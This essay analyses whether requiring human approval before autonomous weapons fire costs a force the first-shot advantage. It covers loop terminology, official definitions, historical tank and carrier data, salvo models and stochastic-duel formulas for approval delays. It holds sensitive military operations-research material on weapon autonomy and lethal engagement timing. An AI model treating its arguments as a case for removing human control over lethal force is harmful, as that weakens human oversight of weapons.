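# The first-shot advantage in combat and whether waiting for human approval of lethal force is a military liability

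## What does it mean for a human to approve a shot?

The first-shot advantage in combat is the lower losses or better chance of winning that a side gains by delivering aimed fire first. Some officers and researchers conclude from it that an armed machine that needs a person's approval to shoot will lose to one that does not.

An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that even an operator who simply accepts the machine's recommendation slows the response. An experiment the U.S. Army ran in 2020 supports one version of this claim, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. The delay is hard to dispute, since reading a screen and pressing a button take time. How much it matters depends on the weapon, the enemy and what exactly the person is approving. "Approval" covers some very different arrangements.

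### From detection to firing

Armed forces divide an attack into steps that they call the kill chain. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, also calls it the "detect-to-engage sequence" in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. Manuals differ on the number of steps. This section uses seven and illustrates them with a gun turret that guards a fuel depot against a small drone.

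The turret's radar detects something moving two kilometers away. The computer tracks the object by joining successive radar returns into a path and predicting where it will be next. The software then uses the object's speed, its size and the flicker of rotor blades in the radar signal to classify it as a small quadcopter and not a bird. Identifying whose quadcopter it is is harder, because the same commercial model may belong to the enemy, to a friendly unit in the next field or to a television crew. The next step is to decide whether to shoot, and at which object first if there are several. After the turret fires, the last step is assessment, in which a camera or the radar shows whether the drone has come down. If it is still flying, the turret goes back to tracking it.

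A person can take part at any of these stages. A soldier might watch the radar for contacts, study the camera picture to work out whose drone it is, press the trigger, or check the wreckage. Computers have done much of the early work in air defense since the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network began to turn radar data into tracks and show its operators which defenses could reach them. The dispute is about the step between deciding to fire and firing.

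The approval delay is the time between the weapon being ready to fire and a person's permission reaching it. An operator who approves the shot while the turret is still turning adds no delay. If the radio link is jammed, the permission may never arrive.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the engagement, meaning one attack on one target or group of targets. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Under full autonomy, which many writers call "human out of the loop", a person activates the weapon, and it then finds and attacks targets without human approval or supervision. The essay on The Cove proposes calling this "human starts the loop" instead, because people still program the weapon, set its limits and switch it on.

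The practical difference shows up most clearly when the person does nothing, because of distraction, overload or a broken link.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If no word comes from the person | Nearest U.S. category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each engagement | The weapon holds its fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the weapon | The weapon fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
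| Full autonomy | Sets limits and activates the weapon | The weapon fires | Autonomous |

The turret uses the same sensors and software up through identification in all three arrangements. They differ only in the final rule, which determines whether the turret fires if it receives an approval signal, fires unless it receives a stop signal, or fires without waiting for a signal. If the designers have built in all three rules, a switch can change the rule instantly, and an enemy looking at the turret from outside cannot tell which one is in use.

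Weapons in service already work like this. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the case to argue that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its engineering and the choice to let it act alone. Letting a weapon act alone removes the wait for approval but does not improve its identification software. A turret that relied on a soldier to tell the enemy's quadcopters from a television crew's will be no better at distinguishing them without the soldier.

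### What the official definitions cover

The U.S. definitions come from the Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

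Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends more on who chooses the target than on who pulls the trigger. The U.S. Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected, and time the shot. If a soldier marks an incoming quadcopter on a screen and the turret then picks the best moment to fire, the turret is semi-autonomous. The soldier may have approved the target well before the gun was ready, in which case the approval caused no delay.

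One approval can also cover several targets. A human can approve an attack on a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though "any tank of this model" is too broad to qualify. Work's paper for CNAS describes an air-dropped American munition, the CBU-105, that glides over such a group and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own armored vehicle. A human approves the attack on the group but not the individual hits. Work calculates that putting a human in the loop for every warhead would take 40 operators, each with seconds to act.

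The limits of this category are vague. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one under the original approval, or whether the group that a human selected no longer exists.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons about as broadly as the United States does, but until a few years ago Britain's definition was far narrower. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had no such weapons. The loop terms also vary. *Warfare*, a 2026 encyclopedia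 entry, uses "on the loop" for a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a human has selected. American usage would make that rifle semi-autonomous and closer to "in the loop".

In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a text that covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life. The 128 states behind the agreement accepted the text as non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a test of capability is very broad, perhaps even covering sensors that might feed data to a weapon. Read literally, the text would also cover the depot's turret if the turret has an automatic setting, even on days when a soldier approves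 every shot. The American definition also depends on what a weapon "can" do and can be read the same way, although the Pentagon's rules take into account how a force intends to use the weapon.

### Approving a shot, approving an area, stopping a weapon

A person can control a weapon by approving each shot, by approving a mission or an area in advance, or by stopping the weapon once it is running. A force can have any of these powers without the others, but people who argue about "human control" often treat them as one.

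A pilot who fires an ordinary heat-seeking missile approves the shot at a particular aircraft, but usually cannot call the missile back after launch. By contrast, no one approved the individual shot with CAPTOR, an American sea mine from 1979 that held a torpedo. A crew chose where to lay the mine, which then listened for enemy submarines and released its torpedo with no one watching. Work argues that the Navy could accept this because the deep sea held no civilian objects, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where not to go.

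Approval in advance is therefore only as good as the limits that come with it. The U.S. military developed a small flying weapon, LOCAAS, to search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It tested well, but according to Work's account for CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things. The larger the area and the longer the search, the more they worried. A data link to an operator could have helped, but it would have added expense and given the enemy another weakness to attack.

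A more recent case shows how loose an area approval can be. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that human operators directed the drone toward the station and that onboard software then appears to have picked the object to hit, probably some propane tanks. Under an earlier draft of the UN text, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human set its target parameters beforehand.

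A supervisor's power to stop a weapon can be weaker than it sounds. In a fast engagement, the supervisor has to notice a mistake, understand it and act before the weapon fires, and according to the essay on The Cove, the supervisor will often be too late. Crews of ships with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's air and missile defense system, know this about its automatic mode. They put much of their effort into getting the settings right before they turn it on, because that is their best chance to prevent a wrong shot.

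### The orders that govern a shot

Approval also normally requires positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, based on the available evidence, that the force may lawfully attack the target. Identification is stricter than classification, because the turret's software may classify a target as a quadcopter with high confidence when nobody knows who is flying it.

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may fire. They can be tighter than the law requires, for example by forbidding the depot's guards to shoot toward a nearby town even at a drone that is plainly hostile. Within them, American and other NATO air defenders work under a weapons control status, a standing order that a commander can raise or lower as the situation changes:

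- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

Under "free" the crew may shoot down the unknown quadcopter, under "tight" they must find out more first, and under "hold" they leave it alone unless it attacks them or they receive an order. This status is separate from whether the weapon has a human in the loop. A human gunner under "weapons free" needs no further permission, but a turret with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person presses the button, whatever the status.

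Waiting for enough evidence is therefore easy to confuse with waiting for a person to approve the shot. Taking the person out removes only the wait for approval. Under "weapons tight", a fully automatic turret would still have to hold its fire until its sensors had established that the quadcopter was hostile, unless its owners had also lowered the standard of proof.

Commanders feel pressure to use the looser settings for force protection, which means keeping their own people and equipment from being killed or destroyed. If the quadcopter is carrying a bomb, it gets closer to the fuel with every second spent identifying it.

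### Weapons that already fire without asking

Armed forces accepted this trade long ago for some kinds of defense. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defense against missiles, can fire without a human approving each shot. So can Aegis and the U.S. Army's ground-based air and missile defense system, Patriot. Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can quickly revert to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Lundgren and Wood note that missile interceptors of this kind, like landmines, have counted as autonomous weapons for decades under the broad definitions. U.S. policy requires a special senior review for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select objects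 and not people as targets.

People still disagree about where else a force should allow this. The essay on The Cove argues for extending it to attack, and doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between offense and defense. If a missile that hits an aircraft or a ship 100 miles away counts as defensive, why is an autonomous weapon offensive when it destroys the same target at its home airfield or in port? But the two cases offer different evidence for approving a shot. The course and speed of an aircraft in flight give some evidence of its intentions, and there is seldom much around it to hit by mistake. On an airfield, the weapon has to find the parked aircraft among trucks, sheds and people, and the aircraft's behavior doesn't help. The quadcopter over the depot falls somewhere between the two.

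## How much does firing first help?

The argument for weapons that fire without human approval depends on the first shot being a large advantage. Armed forces teach that it is, and records of real fights mostly support this. It is less clear that the side firing first does well because it decided faster, which is what matters when judging the effect of an approval delay.

### What officers learn about the first shot

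The best-known rule about firing first is "attack effectively first", which is how Wayne Hughes, a U.S. Navy captain who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, summed up naval tactics. Isegoria's *The difference between a good officer and a poor one is about ten seconds* lists it with other maxims from his textbook. In *Naval Tactics and Their Influence on Strategy, Pt. 1*, Hughes explains that the sea has no hills or prepared positions, so a defending fleet gets none of the help that ground gives a defending army. A fleet commander keeps nothing in reserve and puts all his energy into hitting the enemy first.

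Fighter pilots have their own version, "first look, first shot, first kill." On land, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps teach commanders to seize the initiative and keep up a tempo the enemy can't match. Much of that teaching goes back to John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one observes), deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Boyd was arguing against wars of attrition, which he thought shared some of the faults of Clausewitz's doctrine, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1982).

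Hughes (1997) criticized this way of talking in *Naval Maneuver Warfare*. Reformers described maneuver warfare as a rapid, violent, coordinated attack, and he asked who would ever recommend a slow, feeble and disorganized one. His complaint is fair. "Be faster than the enemy" is good advice, as is "be stronger than the enemy", but neither helps a commander judge how much advantage a given second gives.

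Chinese military writers also want faster decisions. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, a chapter by Watson published by an American defense study center, summarizes their idea of "intelligentized warfare". She says they care more about putting AI into command systems, data processing and planning than about autonomous weapons themselves, and that they want a force to understand events and act before its enemy has organized a response. Most of that speed would come before anyone asks for permission to shoot, so an army could have nearly all of it and still require human approval to fire.

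Soldiers also learn to wait. In an ambush, the leader holds everyone's fire until the enemy is well inside the area the weapons cover, because a shot at the first man to appear warns the rest. Hughes's word "effectively" implies similar restraint with missiles, because a salvo too small to get through the enemy's defenses leaves the attacker with fewer missiles and may give away its position.

Sometimes a force is not allowed to fire first. Hughes describes a commander of the U.S. Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean who knew that he needed to attack effectively first but that American policy would probably forbid it. He could only hope for enough freedom to move his ships out of a bad position in time, and for rules of engagement that let him stop the enemy from tracking them. The U.S. Navy had faced this constraint since 1945. Isegoria's *The ascendancy of the ship lasted a mere moment* (2026)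 describes a fleet that could never attack first in the nuclear age and used its interceptors and missiles to gain time for a strike ashore. The Soviet Union's enormous effort to counter American carriers suggests that this method worked. In both cases the fleet had to wait for a government's decision, and changing its weapons would not have shortened the wait.

### Seeing first and deciding faster

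After a side sees the enemy, it has to identify the target, decide whether to fire, get permission and aim. It can therefore fire first by seeing the enemy earlier or by completing those steps faster.

Suppose two tank crews each need eight seconds between seeing a target and firing, and crew A sees crew B 60 seconds before B sees A. This detection lead gives A 60 seconds in which it can fire and B cannot yet fire back. If A has to wait ten seconds for someone's approval, it can still fire 50 seconds before B. But if the crews come round a corner and see each other at the same instant, the same wait lets B fire ten seconds before A, and A may not survive.

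So the same approval delay can be harmless or fatal. To find out which is more common, we would need to know when each side saw the other and when each fired, across many fights. Historical records rarely include those times. The best include who fired first, what each side lost, and some remarks on how the fight came about.

### American tank fights, 1944–45

David Hardison (1954), an analyst at the U.S. Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, used the wartime papers of two American armored divisions to reconstruct 129 small actions in France, Belgium and Germany between August 1944 and March 1945. He defined an engagement as beginning when one side aimed direct fire at the other. For 68 engagements, he could establish which side did so first, how many weapons each side had, and how many it lost. The weapons were mostly tanks, along with anti-tank guns and self-propelled guns.

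| Who fired first | Engagements | Losses of the side firing first | Losses of the side firing second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 11 | 12 of 88 (14%) | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Defender | 57 | 22 of 238 (9%) | 154 of 397 (39%) |
| All | 68 | 34 of 326 (10%) | 184 of 461 (40%) |

The side that fired second lost four times as large a share of its weapons as the side that fired first, even though the sides that fired first had fewer weapons in total. Attackers and defenders both lost a smaller share when they fired first. Defenders lost 9 percent of their weapons when they fired first and 47 percent when they fired second, while attackers lost 14 and 39 percent. The gap between attackers and defenders was much smaller. In the 77 engagements where Hardison knew who was attacking, attackers lost 32 percent and defenders 17 percent. He suspected that defenders did well partly because they usually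 got to fire first.

The data are still limited and untidy. Hardison asked for caution and admitted that deciding where one engagement ended and the next began was often arbitrary. Near Arracourt, in September 1944, four American tank destroyers in a dip behind a ridge destroyed German Panther tanks each time some appeared, eight in all, without losing a vehicle. Hardison counted this as four engagements. He also counted a series of German thrusts at two American platoons on a hill as several engagements, though he remarked that it might be better to treat them as one. The 68 cases therefore amount to fewer than 68 independent tests. But the first-shot advantage remains without the eleven fights in which tank destroyers fired first on Panthers, with losses of 12 percent for the side firing first and 37 percent for the other.

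The row for attackers is the least reliable because it rests on eleven engagements, and one of them accounts for six of the twelve weapons that attackers lost after firing first. That engagement was the second American attack on the same German defenders. In the first attack, the Germans let 15 Shermans cross about 800 yards of open field, then opened fire and destroyed six without loss. In the second, the Americans advanced behind heavy smoke and fired first. They took the position and captured all six German weapons, but again lost six of 15 tanks.

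A more serious problem is that the side that fired first usually had other advantages. In one of the successful attacks, which Hardison calls "a classic engagement", American artillery pinned down seven Panthers while five Shermans closed to within 200 yards. The artillery then stopped and the Shermans opened fire from the flanks. Together with infantry carrying bazookas, they destroyed all seven Panthers without loss. The Shermans did fire first, but the Americans had already found the Panthers, pinned them down and reached their flanks, so it is hard to tell how much the first shot contributed.

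Hardison thought the advantage had several sources, including knowing exactly where the enemy was, being able to use the ground, and killing quickly once an advantage existed. Only the last has much to do with speed, and it depends on loading, aiming and hitting the target as well as on the crew's decision. His main conclusion was that crews on both sides could not find out where the enemy's weapons were. In 100 of the 129 actions one side lost nothing, which he took as a sign that its opponent usually had not known it was there.

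His appendix also has cases in which the winning side could have fired much earlier and chose not to:

- German anti-tank gunners watched 15 Shermans drive 1,500 yards in view of at least one gun before they fired. They destroyed four and lost no guns. At ten miles an hour, that drive takes about five minutes.
- Outside one town, German crews let a column of 12 American tanks come within 300 yards and then fired from the front and both flanks. They destroyed six and lost nothing.
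- On a night when nobody could see farther than 50 yards, American crews held their fire so as not to give away their positions and to be sure of hitting with the first round. They lost one tank of 11 and destroyed two of five.

A gunner who is going to wait five minutes anyway can ask his headquarters for permission without losing anything, if the radio works. The table correctly counts these fights as victories for firing first, but the winners were in no hurry to fire.

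The side that fired first sometimes did worse. In one engagement, German tanks opened fire first from about 2,000 yards. The shooting lasted six hours, and the only casualty on either side was a German tank. In another, a Sherman on reconnaissance stopped to fire at a haystack, and a hidden anti-tank gun destroyed it as soon as it stood still.

Speed did decide some fights. Hardison describes engagements in which both sides were moving and presumably noticed each other at the same time. He thought cover and surprise mattered less in these, and that the side that could deliver killing rounds sooner might win on that alone. In one, five Shermans and three Panthers "stumbled across each other" at 700 yards with no cover. The Americans fired first, destroyed all three Panthers and lost one tank. A crew that had to wait for approval would have been in serious danger there. Hardison doesn't count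 how many of his 129 actions were of this kind, but he treats them as exceptions to the general pattern.

His two recommendations for better tanks follow the same division. He wanted crews to have better means of detecting enemy weapons and to need less time to score a killing hit after identifying a target. An approval delay would add to the time between identification and the hit, so his study gives some support to removing it. But he also warned that surprise and concealment would probably matter less in a massed tank battle. The engagements he studied involved about 13 weapons on average, and most ended quickly.

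### A British estimate

British Army researchers reached a similar result by another route. Senn and Shephard (1952), in *Tank Effectiveness*, compared a theory of tank fighting with 79 actions between German and British tanks. Their measure, E, is the number of British tanks that one German tank is worth. It comes from the equation

A₀² − A² = E²(X₀² − X²)

where A₀ and X₀ are the British and German tanks at the start and A and X are those left at the end. The squares reflect the assumption that numbers count double, because a larger side both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. With E at 2, ten German tanks would be an even match for 20 British ones.

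The researchers calculated E from each tank's gun and armor. They multiplied the rate of fire by the chance that a round would hit and kill to get the kill rate, and they assumed that neither side fired first. They then looked at the 24 actions in their sample for which they knew which side had fired first.

| German tank | Calculated E | E when the Germans fired first | E when the British fired first |
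|---|---|---|---|
| Panther | 1.45 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Tiger | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

A Panther was worth two Shermans if it fired first and slightly less than one if it did not. Senn and Shephard estimate that firing first raised E roughly 30 to 50 percent above its calculated value. Because E is squared in the equation, that gain roughly doubles the number of enemy tanks destroyed for each tank lost, and this doubling is the figure to compare with Hardison's fourfold difference. Hardison's figure is also larger because it compares firing first with firing second, while Senn and Shephard compare firing first with an average in between.

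Neither study establishes the cause. Senn and Shephard deliberately left surprise, concealment and tactical skill out of their calculated values, so the 30 to 50 percent includes any effect those factors had. Twenty-four actions are also too few to separate these factors.

The estimate for larger forces is much rougher. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.2 for complete surprise and by 1.10 for minor surprise, with the effect fading over three days. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), Dupuy set these values by judgment, from the gap between real results and his model's predictions, and never tested them against his data. Even if they are about right, an advantage that lasts for days has little to do with how long an operator takes to approve an attack.

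### In the air

Pilots' lore is mostly about eyesight, even though aircraft in combat close on each other at hundreds of miles an hour, which should make air combat the best case for speed. Since the First World War, pilots have taught beginners that the aircraft that shoots you down is usually one you never saw.

If that is right, how quickly the victim could decide made no difference, because he never had a decision to make. An attacker who approaches unseen from behind may have time to check the markings on the target's wings, and perhaps to ask a controller for clearance, before the target reacts. He doesn't have long, because another aircraft may be coming up behind him. The lore should be discounted somewhat because it comes from survivors, and the pilots who were killed could not report what they saw. If some of them saw the attack but reacted too slowly, their deaths would be evidence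 for a different rule from the one that pilots teach.

When two pilots have each other on radar at long range, both know that a fight is coming. Who shoots first then depends on whose missile has the longer range and who can first be sure that the other aircraft is hostile. An approval delay matters here, but so does the time needed for positive identification.

### Ships and salvos

Naval theory allows a cleaner test, because an analyst can change the order of fire and leave everything else alone. Hughes worked out a simple model of missile combat in which each side fires one salvo, the defenders intercept part of it, and the missiles that get through put ships out of action. If Blue fires at Red, then

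Red's losses = u(βB − yA)

Here B is the number of Blue ships and β is the number of accurate missiles each one fires. A is the number of Red ships, y is the number of missiles each Red ship intercepts, and u is the share of a ship that one hit puts out of action. Red's losses can't be less than zero or more than A.

In the original salvo model, both sides fire at once. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) changes this so that one side's missiles land before the other side shoots back. In the paper's example, Blue has four ships and Red has five. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, intercepts two incoming ones, and is out of action after three hits.

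If both sides fire at once, Red sends 20 missiles, Blue intercepts eight, and the other 12 disable all four Blue ships. Red intercepts ten of Blue's 16 missiles, and the other six disable two Red ships. If Blue fires first, it disables those two ships before they can fire. The three remaining Red ships fire 12 missiles, Blue again intercepts eight, and the other four disable 1.33 Blue ships instead of four. Armstrong calculates that one ship that fires first is worth 1.74 identical ships that fire second here.

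But if Red has eight ships, the order makes no difference. Red can then intercept all 16 of Blue's missiles, and Red's own salvo destroys Blue whether Red fires first, second or at the same time. More generally, Armstrong shows that firing first helps less as the enemy becomes more numerous, better defended or harder to put out of action. It helps most when each side can badly damage the other with one salvo.

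He then used historical records to apply a version of the model that includes chance to the Battle of the Coral Sea on May 8, 1942, when American and Japanese carriers struck each other at about the same time. The table shows the average number of carriers on each side that would have been put out of action.

| U.S. carriers | Order of attack | U.S. losses | Japanese losses (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
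| 2 | Simultaneous, as happened | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | U.S. first | 0.17 | 1.44 |
| 2 | U.S. second | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Simultaneous | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| 1 | U.S. first | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Armstrong calculates that with two carriers, striking first would have saved the Americans nearly all of their losses and been worth more than adding a third carrier. A lone carrier would have gained almost nothing by striking first, because it could not have done enough damage to weaken the Japanese reply. In Hughes's rule, "effectively" means doing that much damage. Armstrong's formulas closely matched computer simulations, but this only confirms the arithmetic, since no one can rerun the battle to test them.

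To strike first, according to Armstrong, one fleet would have had to spot the other sooner, as happened at Midway a month later. It would also have needed a long lead. Isegoria's *The evolution of firepower warrants deep reflection* puts the reach of a Second World War air wing at 200 nautical miles or more, which is an 80-minute flight at 150 knots. A carrier that launches its own strike during those 80 minutes still gets to attack, even if it is on fire when its pilots return. A fleet at that distance therefore had to be well over an hour behind to suffer the fate in the table's third row. A minute spent getting an admiral's approval would not have moved the Americans from one row to another.

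Hughes put scouting, the gathering and delivery of information about the enemy, near the center of his theory for this reason. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, Hughes (1992) calls it crucial to success and warns against using his equations without realistic figures for it. In his view, a ship that can outrange its enemies and reliably find and target all of them is safe as long as it can do its job from a distance. Better scouting can even make up for having fewer ships. Isegoria's passage on firepower describes a side outnumbered two to one winning a missile battle through better scouting and command and control. Command and control includes making decisions, so quick decisions account for part of that win.

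### When both sides can see

The evidence so far comes mostly from fights in which one side was hidden. A supporter of autonomous weapons can reply that such fights are becoming rarer. If drones, satellites and radars show each side where the other is, neither will spot the other much earlier, and more fights will resemble those in which Shermans and Panthers ran into each other unexpectedly. Decision speed would then determine who fires first.

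Hughes, in *Naval Operations*, observed that processing information had become harder than collecting it, and that commanders needed someone to reduce the mass of data to something they could act on. When a force has more sensor data than it can process, its sensors may detect an enemy long before anyone notices him. Watson argues more broadly that advantage is moving from weapons to the speed and coherence of decisions, but she supports this with reasoning and a hypothetical crisis, not with losses from actual fights. She also wants a force to be able to regulate its own speed, because leaders who fear that any delay will be fatal may attack on a false warning.

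However, constant surveillance also gives the human more time to decide. An operator who has watched an enemy ship for six hours as it sails toward missile range can approve the attack before the ship gets there. The delay matters when the target appears suddenly, inside the range of both sides, and no one had a chance to decide about it beforehand. Duel formulas can estimate the effect of each second of delay in those fights.

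Besides taking time, asking for approval can reveal a weapon to the enemy. The weapon may have to transmit its request, and an enemy who picks up the transmission may find the weapon before it finds them. At Midway, the three American carriers kept radio silence and stayed undetected until they had found the four Japanese carriers. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Building Maritime Operations from the Bottom Up*, a 2025 collection of essays in Hughes's honor includes one on naval communications that argues for sending less to gain surprise. A submarine drone or a small boat close to an enemy coast may be in more danger from the signal than from the delay.

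## What does a delay before firing cost?

The theory of stochastic duels, a branch of operations research, can be used to calculate how much a delay before firing lowers a shooter's chance of winning. Clinton Ancker, an American analyst, began work on it in 1955 at a research office run by Johns Hopkins University for the U.S. Army. Ancker recalls in *The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels* (1966) that the office was comparing weapons by playing out one-against-one fights by hand, with chance deciding each shot, and that a formula would be far quicker. Williams and Ancker published the general solution in *Stochastic Duels* (1963).

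Their "fundamental duel" has two fighters, A and B, who start at the same moment with unloaded weapons and unlimited ammunition and shoot at each other until one is dead. Each has a fixed chance of killing with any one round, and the time between rounds varies at random. Each side's kill rate matters most. A gun that fires 12 rounds a minute, each with a 50 percent chance of killing, has a kill rate of 0.1 per second. With no return fire, it needs ten seconds on average to destroy its target.

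The kill rates and waiting times in the examples that follow are illustrative. They don't come from measurements of any weapon.

### Waiting under fire

Call the two kill rates a and b. In the simplest version of the duel, a fighter's chance of scoring in the next second is the same however long the fight has lasted. If A's kill rate is three times B's, A scores first in three fights out of four. In general:

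P(A wins) = a/(a + b)

Now suppose that A's weapon is ready but must wait T seconds for approval, while B is already shooting. To win, A must first survive the wait. Its chance of doing so is e^(−bT), where e is about 2.718. If A survives, both sides are alive and firing, and the duel begins afresh with the usual odds. A's chance of winning is therefore the product of the two:

P(A wins) = e^(−bT) × a/(a + b)

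The table applies this to evenly matched sides.

| Kill rate of each side | Average time to kill | A wins with no wait | 1-second wait | 5-second wait | 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 1 second | 50% | 18% | 0.3% | Almost never |
| 0.1 per second | 10 seconds | 50% | 45% | 30% | 7% |
| 0.01 per second | 100 seconds | 50% | Just under 50% | 48% | 41% |

*minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, a proposal from the policy group ARI, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the engagement, because in many situations human judgment becomes "presumptively unreliable" with less time. In the table, a five-second delay lowers A's win rate by about two percentage points in the slowest fight and 20 in the middle one. In the fastest, A loses nearly every time.

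The difference comes from the enemy's kill rate, b. For short waits, A loses a share of its chances roughly equal to b multiplied by the length of the wait, T. If A waits one second, it loses about a tenth of its chances against an enemy with a kill rate of 0.1 per second, and about a hundredth against one with a rate of 0.01.

A's own kill rate does not appear in the waiting factor, so a better gun helps A only after the wait ends. If the enemy's kill rate is 0.1, A needs a kill rate 4.7 times as high to have even odds after a five-second wait. After a seven-second wait no gun is good enough, because A is more likely than not to be dead before it fires. If the enemy's kill rate is 0.01, A needs a kill rate only 11 percent higher than the enemy's to make up for a five-second wait.

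The waiting factor is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. Quade (1949), in *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero*, analyzed for the RAND Corporation a duel in which shots take time to arrive. Ancker (1966), in *Stochastic Duels with Time-Of-Flight Included*, derived the factor e^(−bT) for a side whose shells take T seconds to land, as in a duel between artillery batteries. An approval delay is worse than a flight time of the same length, because a shell already in the air can still kill B after A is dead. If B's shots arrive instantly, every victory that A loses to flight time becomes a fight in which both sides die. If A is killed while waiting for approval to fire, B survives.

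Human operators answer some requests faster than others, and this variation reduces the disadvantage of waiting. Ancker also analyzed a random delay averaging T seconds, for which the factor becomes 1/(1 + bT). With kill rates of 0.1, an average wait of five seconds leaves A with a 33 percent chance of winning, compared with 30 percent for a fixed delay. At 20 seconds, the chances are 17 percent and 7 percent. The random delay gives A better chances because A wins many of the fights in which the answer comes quickly. But the distribution behind this formula includes many almost instant answers, which no person could give, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

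### Losing a turn, or many turns

With slow-firing weapons, a longer delay can lower a shooter's chance of winning in steps. Groves (1964), in *The Mathematical Analysis of a Simple Duel*, studied duels with fixed firing intervals for the U.S. Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. In his first example, A fires, B replies 15 seconds later, and each then fires every 30 seconds. B is the better shot, with a 40 percent chance of a kill per shot against A's 30 percent, but A, firing first, wins 52 percent of the time.

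B has the same chance of winning whether it replies after one second or 29, because A gets exactly one unanswered shot in either case. At 31 seconds, A gets a second unanswered shot and B's chance of winning drops from 48 to 34 percent. Waiting for approval may therefore have no effect on a crew's chance of winning if the approval arrives before the enemy has reloaded, but a slightly longer wait lowers that chance substantially.

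In another of Groves's examples, A fires five shots a minute and kills with 20 percent of them, while B fires two a minute and kills with 80 percent. B therefore has the higher kill rate once both are firing. But because B needs 30 seconds to return fire, A wins 53 percent of the duels and B wins 46 percent, with both sides dying in the rest.

It also matters whether a person approves the whole engagement or every round. Ancker analyzed gunners who wait for each shell to land before preparing the next, and the same mathematics applies to a weapon that needs new permission after each miss. For example, two guns might each have a kill rate of 0.1 per second and face an enemy with the same rate. The first gun fires every five seconds on average and kills with half its shots, while the second fires every second and kills with one shot in ten.

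| A's gun | No approval | One 5-second approval for the engagement | A 5-second approval for each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and accurate | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Fast and inaccurate | 50% | 30% | 11% |

The second gun usually needs many rounds to score a kill, so with a delay before each one, it spends most of the fight waiting. Approving each round from a machine gun would be absurd, and no one seriously proposes it. But the same problem could arise less obviously if a weapon's software treated every new burst, or every brief loss of the target, as a new engagement requiring fresh approval.

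### Who saw whom first

If A sees B first, A may get its answer before B can shoot, so A is not always under fire while it waits.

Suppose A has a detection lead of L seconds and the approval takes T seconds, which is less than L. A then has L − T seconds of free shooting. B survives that with a chance of e^(−a(L−T)), after which the ordinary duel begins and B wins it with a chance of b/(a + b). A loses only if B both survives the free shooting and wins the duel:

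P(A wins) = 1 − e^(−a(L−T)) × b/(a + b)

Ancker (1978), in *Theory of Stochastic Duels*, derived a more general formula in which the lead varies from fight to fight. It reduces to this one when the lead is fixed. With kill rates of 0.1 and a 20-second lead, A wins 93 percent of the time if it fires at once and 89 percent if it waits five seconds for approval.

If the approval takes longer than A's lead, A is under fire for the excess time, and the earlier waiting factor applies to that time. If B sees A first, the approval delay adds to B's lead. The next table shows the effect of a five-second approval delay in each situation when both kill rates are 0.1.

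| Who could fire first without an approval delay | A wins with no wait | A wins after a 5-second wait | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by 20 seconds | 93% | 89% | 4 |
| A, by 5 seconds | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Both at once | 50% | 30% | 20 |
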